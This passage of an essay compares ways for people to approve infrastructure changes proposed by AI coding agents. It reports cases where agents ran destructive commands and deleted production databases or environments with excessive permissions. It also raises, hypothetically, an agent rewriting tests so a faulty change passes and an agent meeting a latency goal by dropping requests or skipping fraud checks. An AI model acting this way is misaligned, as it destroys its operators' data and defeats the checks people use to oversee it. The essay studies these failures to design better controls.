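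People also make this mistake without an agent. In a Railway forum post, *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi reports running the same command by hand and losing every table. Another user's report, *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command* (2026), includes the full command line. The command sets the shadow database to `$DATABASE_URL`, a variable that contained the production address, so even someone who understood the option couldn't have seen the error by reading the command.

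Prisma had already tried to protect users from their agents. Prisma (2025) announced that its tool would detect common coding agents and require explicit permission before they could run `prisma migrate reset`, which empties a database. On 17 July 2026, Prisma (2026) extended the check to `prisma db push --accept-data-loss`. Eleven days later, the Reddit user lost the database through a third command.

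In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026), Prisma's head of engineering for the tool, proposes changing what a person approves. Someone who adds the option `--accept-data-loss` accepts whatever the command turns out to destroy. In Prisma 8, approval covers only the destructive operations listed in the current plan, such as dropping a particular column. Prisma 8 also computes migrations by comparing two descriptions without connecting to any database, so an agent has no shadow database to misdirect. Each migration includes the version of the database it starts from and will not run on any other.

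Madden is promoting his company's product and reports no test of it with agents. But his design responds to the failure, because it makes the preview harmless and ties the approval to specific losses. He concedes that no tool can stop a process with production credentials from connecting directly and running any command.

### The disputed outage at Amazon

Sometimes the basic facts of a case are in dispute. The Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption at AWS in mid-December 2025 after Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, changed a system. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people and that Amazon never published its internal report. According to The Decoder's summary of the story, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let the agent act without oversight, it had an operator's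 permissions, and nobody else had to review the change.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the problem, and it called the newspaper's claim of a second such event "entirely false".

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Amazon disputes the cause and the scale, but neither confirms nor denies in its statement that Kiro deleted anything. If a role gave an agent too much access and the agent then deleted an environment, people could blame either the role or the agent.

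It is also unclear what anyone approved. In PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, an AWS spokesperson says that Kiro asks for authorization by default before taking any action. One of the newspaper's sources says that the engineers let the agent work "without intervention". Both statements could be true if somebody had changed the default. If Kiro did delete and recreate the environment, a prompt to approve the deletion command or a plan listing the replacement would have shown the danger. An edited description of the desired state might not have. The published accounts don't specify which interface Kiro used, so the case isn't evidence for any of them.

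Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The reviewer decides who or what may act on production, but not which actions they may take.

### Deletions without an agent

Amazon argued that a misconfigured role could have caused the same trouble with any tool or by hand. Older incidents support the general point that people delete production systems without an agent.

In the conference talk *How Spotify Accidentally Deleted All Its Kube Clusters with No User Impact*, Xia (2019) described how the music streaming company lost its Kubernetes clusters. Spotify had three in production, in Europe, the United States and Asia. Xia deleted the first, a cluster of 50 machines running dozens of workloads, apparently mistaking it for a test cluster. He took 3.25 hours to restore it, partly because the scripts for creating clusters had bugs and couldn't resume after a failure.

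To prevent another accidental deletion, his team began describing the clusters in Terraform. A month later, this work caused more deletions. The automatic builds that checked each pull request were changing shared state without the team's knowledge, and someone merged two pull requests in the wrong order. The team tried to recreate the missing cluster by merging the remaining pull request, but the run lacked permissions. The engineers granted sufficient permissions, but these differed from the original ones, which changed Terraform's representation of the clusters and made the incident worse. This second incident lasted from eight in the evening until five in the morning.

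As in the Prisma case, a step that engineers expected only to check a change had altered a real system. The pull requests also hadn't shown reviewers what Terraform would do. Spotify afterwards added the output of a dry run to each pull request as a comment and made the build fail if that output contained words such as "destroy". It also required an approving review and an up-to-date branch. Reviewers still approved desired states, but they could also see the planned changes.

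Listeners noticed nothing, because Spotify had moved only part of each service to Kubernetes. When the clusters disappeared, traffic went to copies on ordinary virtual machines.

Two other organisations each had an accident that resembles part of what happened at Spotify. The Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2020-09-21* (2020) reports that a script for deleting a test cluster ran against the British ministry's production cluster because kubectl was pointing to the wrong one. Some users lost access to services, and staff took just over three hours to resolve the incident. At InfluxData, a database company, the error was in a description of the desired state. Spencer and Kocjan's *Effective Disaster Recovery* (2022) reports that a one-line configuration change removed all the computing capacity from one of the company's busiest production clusters and caused an outage of several hours.

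Agents' speed makes such accidents easier. Claude started to create the hundred resources while Grigorev was still puzzling over them. But a slower actor isn't necessarily safer, because according to Xia's slides, a cluster deletion can't be stopped once it has begun.

### What incident reports can prove

One well-documented incident can show that something is possible. Grigorev's incident shows that a person who teaches Terraform can accept a destroy command without knowing what it will destroy, and the Prisma losses show that running a comparison can erase a database.

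Incident reports are much less useful for comparing forms of approval, because nobody counts the changes that went well. Suppose five of a million changes that agents make by command destroy a database, as does one of 10,000 they make through pull requests. Readers would see five times as many stories about commands, even though the loss rate would be twenty times as high for pull requests (100 per million, compared with five per million). The real loss rate could just as well be higher for commands.

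The people who publish are also a selected group, because an engineer who reads a plan, sees that it would delete a database and cancels the run has no story anyone would report. Those who publish may have something to defend or sell. When Crane wrote his account, he was demanding his data back and had contacted lawyers, and Railway and Amazon were protecting their reputations.

The AI Incident Database lists three reports of the Prisma case, but two of them retell the third, the original Reddit post, so they amount to one account. One retelling dates the incident to early August, although Antipov had already written about it on 30 July. Madden's article explains how Prisma could have caused such a loss, but adds no independent evidence that this one happened as described.

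Separating causes is even harder. The DataTalks.Club case can't show how much the missing approval contributed, because several different precautions could each have prevented the loss. A shared state file or a separate Terraform project would have prevented the duplicates. Unpacking the archive elsewhere would have kept the destroy command away from production, and deletion protection would have saved the database. A pause with a readable plan might also have stopped the run, but we read Grigorev's account knowing how it ends. At eleven at night, he would have been looking at a long list of resources that he believed were duplicates, and he might well have typed "yes".

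## Which form of approval suits which agent task?

Grigorev now runs every Terraform command himself, which suits one careful person with one platform. Companies that sell infrastructure tools have to recommend a form of approval for all their customers. They disagree about which one, partly because they have different tasks in mind.

### Proposals without production credentials

HashiCorp's *HCP Terraform is the control plane for AI-driven infrastructure* describes a design in which the agent commits to its own branches and holds no cloud credentials. When a person merges the agent's change into a protected branch, HashiCorp's service computes a plan, estimates its cost and checks it against the organisation's policies. The run stops if the plan breaks a mandatory policy, but breaking an advisory policy only produces a warning. Applying the plan also requires approval. The run gets access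 to one cloud account and loses that access when it ends.

HashiCorp thinks agents should test their own work but doesn't count those tests as a control, because an agent can make the same mistake in the change and in the test. If the shop's agent misread a request for six copies as sixty, it would write sixty in the file and then confirm that the file contained sixty.

Red Hat, which sells a version of Kubernetes, recommends GitOps for AI systems mainly because people make mistakes. One of its architects joined a team that ran a shared cluster by hand, and an engineer there admitted that one mistake had nearly wiped out the whole environment. The architect offered to build a new cluster managed entirely through GitOps, and the team now tries every change on a development cluster first. Red Hat adds that regulated companies must be able to show which person or agent started each change and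 whether they had the right privileges.

Red Hat overstates some of its claims. In its example, an administrator orders 1,000 graphics processors instead of ten, at about $3 an hour each, and wastes a six-figure sum before the morning meeting. At that price, sixteen hours would cost $48,000, not six figures. A pull request would stop the typo only if the reviewer noticed the two extra zeros or a policy capped the number. Red Hat's promise that a single `git revert` restores the last good state without downtime also doesn't hold for the shop's encrypted database.

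### Direct calls to the cloud

Spacelift, whose platform runs Terraform and similar tools, argues for skipping the repository. A user of its product Intent makes a request in ordinary language, such as asking for a storage bucket for temporary files. Intent then calls the cloud provider's API through Terraform's provider plug-ins, without using description files or computing a plan. Spacelift's policy engine checks each action and can refuse it or hold it for approval. To undo a change, the user asks Intent to delete the resources or return them to an earlier state.

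Salivio (2026) reports in *Spacelift unveils AI suite to speed cloud infrastructure* that Intent became generally available in March 2026 after a preview. Spacelift calls description files combined with GitOps "unbeatable" for mission-critical workloads, but offers Intent for prototypes, tests and other non-critical work. Spacelift (2026) argues that production pipelines get clogged when teams push every experiment through them.

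Experiments sometimes become products, though. A team can export description files for what Intent built, and whoever reviews those files is then approving resources that already exist and that customers may already use. Giving Intent a cloud account separate from production would at least make moving an experiment into production a deliberate step.

System Initiative, another infrastructure company, argued that an agent editing description files has to understand the language, the repository's layout and the cloud provider's rules all at once, which breaks down in large systems. It also called direct API calls by agents "an incredible risk". Its product kept a database of both the actual and the desired configuration, and an agent made its changes in a simulated copy, called a change set. According to *Collaborating with AI on Infrastructure, Safely*, a change set showed how an edit would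 affect other resources and which create, update and delete actions it would need. A person could review all this before anything reached the cloud.

When someone changed production, the product updated every open change set so that reviewers judged each change against the current state of production. But if the product updates a change set after a reviewer approves it, the approval may no longer match the contents.

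In RedMonk's *“Absolute AI Maximalist” Adam Jacob on Building Software That Builds Software*, Jacob, the company's chief executive, says "nobody liked" the product because it was too weird and too complicated. A team of about five at the company now builds a different tool, Swamp. Engineers get no protection from an approval system they refuse to use, although we can learn little from his account about whether change sets were safe.

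### When engineers still write scripts

Google's *Imperative vs. Declarative Change Workflows with Dominic Hutton & Niccolo' Cascarano* is a conversation about changes made by human engineers. Hutton works at HashiCorp, and Cascarano has spent ten years on Google's declarative delivery system, yet both see uses for scripts. Hutton writes one when he needs something quickly, but leans towards declarative descriptions when the work has to last for years and other people have to maintain it. Cascarano would use a script for an emergency data migration that the declarative system doesn't support. He prefers emergency operations that a team has prepared in advance, because a typo in a hurried script can affect things it wasn't meant to and make the outage worse.

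Hutton and Cascarano also discuss how hard each form is to read and write. Hutton describes asking new colleagues to read 400 lines of shell commands. They say they have, but he doesn't believe them. Cascarano says a team moving to descriptions is lucky if half its system is already modelled. Most of the rest may be in documents, and about a tenth is only in people's heads.

An agent can write a description about as quickly as a script, so Hutton's argument from speed is somewhat weaker for agents. But the agent has no access to what an engineer knows and hasn't written down, and the reviewer still has to read whatever the agent writes.

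### Five questions about a task

A team can choose a unit of approval by asking five questions about the task:

1. Can someone write down the end state? If the same description fits the system before and after the task, a desired state can't express the change.
2. Is every acceptable route harmless? A reconciler may take any route into G. If one of them loses data, a person should approve the steps.
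3. Do the files cover everything the change affects? If they don't, the plan will leave something out.
4. Can the team undo the change, including its effects on data and customers?
5. How soon must it happen? If a fault costs sales every minute, the team has to approve the response before the fault occurs.

| Task | End state | Routes | Coverage | Undo | Deadline | What to approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
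| Scale a service | Easy to write | Harmless if the database has room | Usually complete | Easy | Days | Desired state and plan |
| Open a firewall port | Easy to write | Harmless | Misses rules made by hand | The rule, but not a data leak | Hours | Desired state and plan, with a policy check |
| Rename a column | Doesn't show the rename | One loses the data | Structure only | Needs a backup | Days | Ordered steps |
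| Restart a stuck process | Same before and after | May drop requests in progress | Not relevant | Dropped requests are lost | Minutes | A named operation, in advance |
| Delete unused volumes | "Unused" is hard to define | Some lose data | Often incomplete | Needs a snapshot | Weeks | Named volumes, with a check |
| Read logs | No change | May expose secrets | Not relevant | Can't undo disclosure | Minutes | Read access, in advance |

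Opening a firewall port is riskier than it looks. Suppose a reporting service at 203.0.113.8 needs to reach the shop's database. The agent should write `203.0.113.8/32`, which admits only that address. If it writes `0.0.0.0/0`, the rule admits all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses. Either edit changes one line in the file and appears as one update in the plan. The team can close the port in a minute, but it can't recover customer records copied in the meantime. A mandatory policy that rejects `0.0.0.0/0` for database ports will catch this mistake more reliably than a tired reviewer.

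For the stuck process, the description "six copies of version 7" is true both before and after the restart. A team can force a restart through the repository by changing a date in the file, but Kubernetes then replaces all six copies, including the five healthy ones. A named operation such as `restart-copy(service=web, copy=3)` restarts only the stuck copy. The program that runs it can check that the other five are serving customers, and the team can approve up to three restarts an hour in advance. If the process gets stuck a fourth time within the hour, another restart probably won't fix the problem, and a person should look at it.

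Unused volumes are hard to identify because the cloud provider can report whether a volume is attached to a machine, but not whether anyone still needs it. On Monday, the agent finds volumes A, B and C unattached, and a reviewer approves their deletion. On Tuesday morning, before the deletion runs that afternoon, a colleague attaches B to a new server and detaches D to move it.

| What the reviewer approved | What the program deletes |
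|---|---|
| "Delete every unattached volume" | A, C and D |
| "Delete A, B and C", detaching them if necessary | A, B and C |
| "Delete A, B and C if they are still unattached" | A and C |

Only the last wording spares both volumes the colleague is using. Volume A could still hold the only copy of last year's accounts, so the operation should take snapshots first and keep them for a while.

### Approving a commit together with a plan

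Scaling the service and opening the port both call for a desired state and a plan. The shop could organise such changes as follows:

1. The agent investigates with credentials that allow it to read the system but not passwords or customers' data.
2. It opens a pull request containing the desired state. It has no right to merge.
3. A pipeline that the agent can't edit computes a plan from the files as they would be after the merge, tests it against the shop's policies and attaches it to the pull request.
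4. A person approves that commit and that plan together, and merges.
5. A separate program, the executor, holds the production credentials. Just before acting, it computes a fresh plan and compares it with the approved one. If the plans match, including the starting values, it applies the fresh plan. Otherwise the approval lapses, and a person looks at the differences.
6. The executor stores the commit, both plans, the approver's name and the result in one record.

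HashiCorp's design contains most of these parts, and its run history keeps the plan, the policy results and the approvals. Its description doesn't include comparing the approved plan with a fresh one, which ties the reviewer's decision to what is later executed. The executor should act only if the commit is unchanged and the two plans are identical.

On Wednesday at 10:00, the shop's agent proposes going from three copies to six, and at 10:30 a reviewer approves the commit and the plan. The change is due to run at 11:30. The table shows what the executor does in five cases.

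| What happened since 10:30 | Fresh plan | What the executor does |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | web service 3 -> 6 | Applies it |
| The agent changed six to sixty | web service 3 -> 60 | Stops, because the commit is new |
| A colleague set eight copies by hand | web service 8 -> 6 | Stops, because the starting value changed |
| A colleague merged the encryption line | web service 3 -> 6, database replaced | Stops, because a deletion appeared |
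| A colleague changed the mail server with Terraform | web service 3 -> 6 | Applies it |

In the last case, Terraform's own check would have rejected a saved plan as stale. Comparing the contents means the reviewer doesn't have to decide on the same change twice.

Exact matching can also be too strict. If an autoscaler changes the number of copies every few minutes, the starting value may never match, which is another reason to leave that number out of the file. A team might also keep an approval valid when the fresh plan contains fewer actions than the approved one, but it shouldn't do so if the fresh plan adds deletions or replacements. A few seconds still pass between the comparison and the action, and a precondition in the request itself, like kubectl's `--current-replicas`, covers part of that gap.

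This arrangement doesn't fit every reconciler. Flux applies whatever somebody merges, without comparing it with an approved plan. With Argo CD, the shop could choose manual sync and have the executor make that comparison before starting each sync. The shop would then lose automatic drift correction, so someone would have to watch for drift and approve the repairs.

### Ordered steps as a versioned job

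The renamed column needs a particular order, but the shop can still review it through a repository. The agent writes the steps as a job and opens a pull request:

```
job: rename-surname
steps:
  1. add column last_name
  2. deploy web version 8, which writes to both columns
     wait until no copy of version 7 is running
  3. copy surname to last_name for existing customers
     check that the two columns match in every row
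  4. deploy web version 9, which reads last_name
     wait until no copy of version 8 is running
  5. deploy web version 10, which no longer uses surname
     wait until no copy of version 9 is running
  6. back up the table and wait for a person's approval
  7. drop column surname
```

The waiting matters as much as the order. If step three ran while a copy of version 7 was still serving customers, that copy could save a new customer's name only in the old column, leaving `last_name` empty.

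The shop keeps working wherever the job stops, whereas stopping the four-step server upgrade partway could leave a server idle. If the program that runs the job records each completed step, it can continue from step four after a crash. The reviewer approves the whole sequence once, and Git keeps the exact version they approved. They decide again just before the only step that destroys data.

Swamp, the tool that Jacob's team now builds, lets agents write operational workflows that people can review. *Swamp tutorial* explains that the agent decides what to build, and ordinary software then runs it repeatably. Swamp also stores the output of every run. Each operation has defined inputs, and a workflow connects the operations in a dependency graph that shows which ones must wait for others. If the agent failed to make step seven depend on step five, the software could drop the column while the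 web service still needed it. A reviewer therefore has to check for missing connections as well as wrong steps.

### How current products ask

Pulumi's agent, Neo, has one setting for when it must ask for approval and another for what it may change. Pulumi warns users not to confuse the two settings.

| Approval mode | Neo asks before |
|---|---|
| Review (the default) | Computing a preview, deploying a change or opening a pull request |
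| Balanced | Deploying a change |
| Auto | Nothing |

Asking for approval before a preview is reasonable, because Pulumi has to run the user's program to compute one, and the Prisma case shows that a preview can do damage.

Neo normally has the permissions of the user it works for. Pulumi's *Neo read-only mode* describes a mode in which Neo can read the infrastructure, compute previews and open pull requests, but can't deploy. Pulumi recommends combining this mode with the Auto setting, so that Neo can work unattended and produce a pull request. That is close to what HashiCorp and Red Hat want. With the user's full permissions, the same Auto setting lets Neo change production without asking anyone.

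Neo can also propose an approach before it starts. The proposal is a description of what Neo will try to do, not a computed plan. Pulumi calls approving it the key control point when Neo will then run without step-by-step oversight. Pulumi notes that after approval, Neo returns to its usual approval mode for individual actions. In Balanced mode, the user therefore still decides whether to deploy.

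How a team manages a resource also affects what its reviewers see. According to Pulumi, Neo proposes pull requests for anything the team manages in code and changes everything else directly through Pulumi's API. A team that wants to review every change through pull requests therefore has to define everything in code first.

Neo can also review other people's pull requests. According to Pulumi's *Code reviews*, it reads the preview and comments on individual lines, but doesn't block the merge. By default, it skips pull requests from bots, so if the shop's agent used a bot account, Neo would review its changes only when somebody asked.

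HashiCorp's server for Terraform connects agents to it through the Model Context Protocol. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP Server*, all the server's groups of tools are on by default, but the tools for the private registry and Terraform's hosted service need a valid access token. Some of the hosted-service tools also need an administrator to set `ENABLE_TF_OPERATIONS` to true. These controls determine what the agent can do, but they don't show a person a particular change. HashiCorp's *Terraform MCP server updates* also describes a tool that attaches sets of policies to workspaces from a chat. The shop should keep that tool away from the agent that proposes changes, because HashiCorp says an agent shouldn't be able to weaken the policies that govern it.

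Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's agent for operating running systems. In Microsoft's *Platform Engineering for the Agentic AI era* (2026), Lheureux and Wright, two employees giving their own views, say it detects incidents, analyses their causes and suggests repairs. The team using it must still choose whether to approve a command or a desired state for each repair. It could approve a restart as a named operation, while a permanent change to memory limits belongs in the repository.

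### Can anyone read all of this?

Reviewers may just skim the pull requests. Jacob told RedMonk that agents can produce several pull requests a day, each thousands of lines long, and that nobody has read Swamp's 150,000 lines of code. Reading a 10,000-line pull request at one line a second, without a break, would take two hours and 47 minutes.

Jacob's team relies on acceptance tests instead, which check whether the finished program does what a user needs. One set of agents can change the code but not the tests, so an agent can't make a faulty change pass by rewriting a test. Infrastructure teams can copy this separation by keeping their policies in a repository that the agent can't write to. Jacob's team can also test a program before users get it, but infrastructure teams can't fully test a change in advance, because no test environment contains exactly the shop's production data. A test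 that runs after a database has been deleted is too late to prevent the loss.

Sorting changes by consequence makes more sense than relying on smaller pull requests, which reduce skimming but wouldn't have shrunk the single line that replaced the shop's database. In a plan with 800 new labels and one deletion, the pipeline can put the deletion at the top, require a separate decision on it and group the labels below. The reviewer then spends most of their time on the entry that could lose the shop's orders, although they still depend on whoever wrote the sorting rules.

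### Who can merge?

GitOps also gives new people access to production. Suppose three engineers at the shop had credentials for the cluster, and twelve people can merge into its repository. After the shop adopts GitOps, all twelve can change production. Anyone who can edit the pipeline, switch off a policy or change which branch the reconciler follows can change it too. An attacker can then reach production through a developer's account instead of needing a cluster password.

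This objection applies to GitOps too, but a repository offers finer control than a shared password. The shop can let only the original three engineers merge changes to the production folder, require approval from someone other than the author, and apply the same rules to the pipeline and the policies. The agent's account doesn't need permission to merge or approve changes.

A rule that authors can't approve their own changes has a gap when agents write the changes. Maria can ask an agent for a change and then approve the pull request it opens under its own name. The repository records two participants, but only one person has looked at the change. If a team wants a second person's judgement, its rule also has to bar whoever gave the agent the task from approving the result.

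### Approving a goal

People could also approve a goal, which is more general than a desired state. *Intent-based System Design and Operation* (Anand, Irvene and colleagues, 2025) proposes that operators state goals and let language models help design, build and run the system. One example goal is a 99th-percentile latency of 100 milliseconds under high load, which means that 99 per cent of requests get an answer within that time. Software would turn this goal into a model of the desired state, the measurements needed to detect problems and the possible remedies.

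The paper presents a vision and doesn't test a complete system. Anand and colleagues list unsolved problems, including conflicting goals and language models that misread instructions. They also want to keep people engaged at important moments "instead of just pressing 'yes'". Asking people to approve goals may make that harder, because almost everyone will agree that a shop should be fast.

A goal makes G much larger. Suppose the shop's web service gets 10,000 requests in a busy minute and answers 9,800 of them (98 per cent) within 100 milliseconds, which misses the goal. The table shows some hypothetical remedies.

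| What the agent does | Answers within 100 ms | Goal met? | What the goal doesn't mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs six copies instead of three | 99.6% | Yes | The web service costs twice as much |
| Rejects 150 slow requests at once with an error | 99.5% | Yes | Customers can't load their pages |
| Skips the fraud check at checkout | 99.3% | Yes | The shop accepts stolen cards |

An error message counts as a very fast response. The percentile can also hide which users have to wait. If checkouts make up one per cent of requests, every checkout could take ten seconds and the shop would still meet its goal.

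The shop could add limits on cost and errors, and each would rule out some bad fixes, but it couldn't list everything it cares about. The fraud check is missing from the goal because nobody expected an agent to remove it.

Lheureux and Wright agree that organisations rely on description files as the record today, because people can review them and compare them with the running system. As a hypothesis about the future, they suggest that policies, architecture diagrams and records of design decisions could become the authoritative record. Agents would generate the description files from these and keep a trace from the stated intent to the API calls and their results. The trace would help an investigator afterwards, but a reviewer would still need a description or a plan before the change to see whether an agent had turned a diagram into a rule admitting `0.0.0.0/0`.

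Approving a goal can work on a small scale. It works for Kubernetes' autoscaler because the autoscaler can change only the number of copies of a service and must stay within the approved limits. The shop could give its agent a latency goal on similar terms. The agent would keep 99 per cent of responses under 100 milliseconds by running between three and twelve copies of the web service, and would ask a person before changing anything else.
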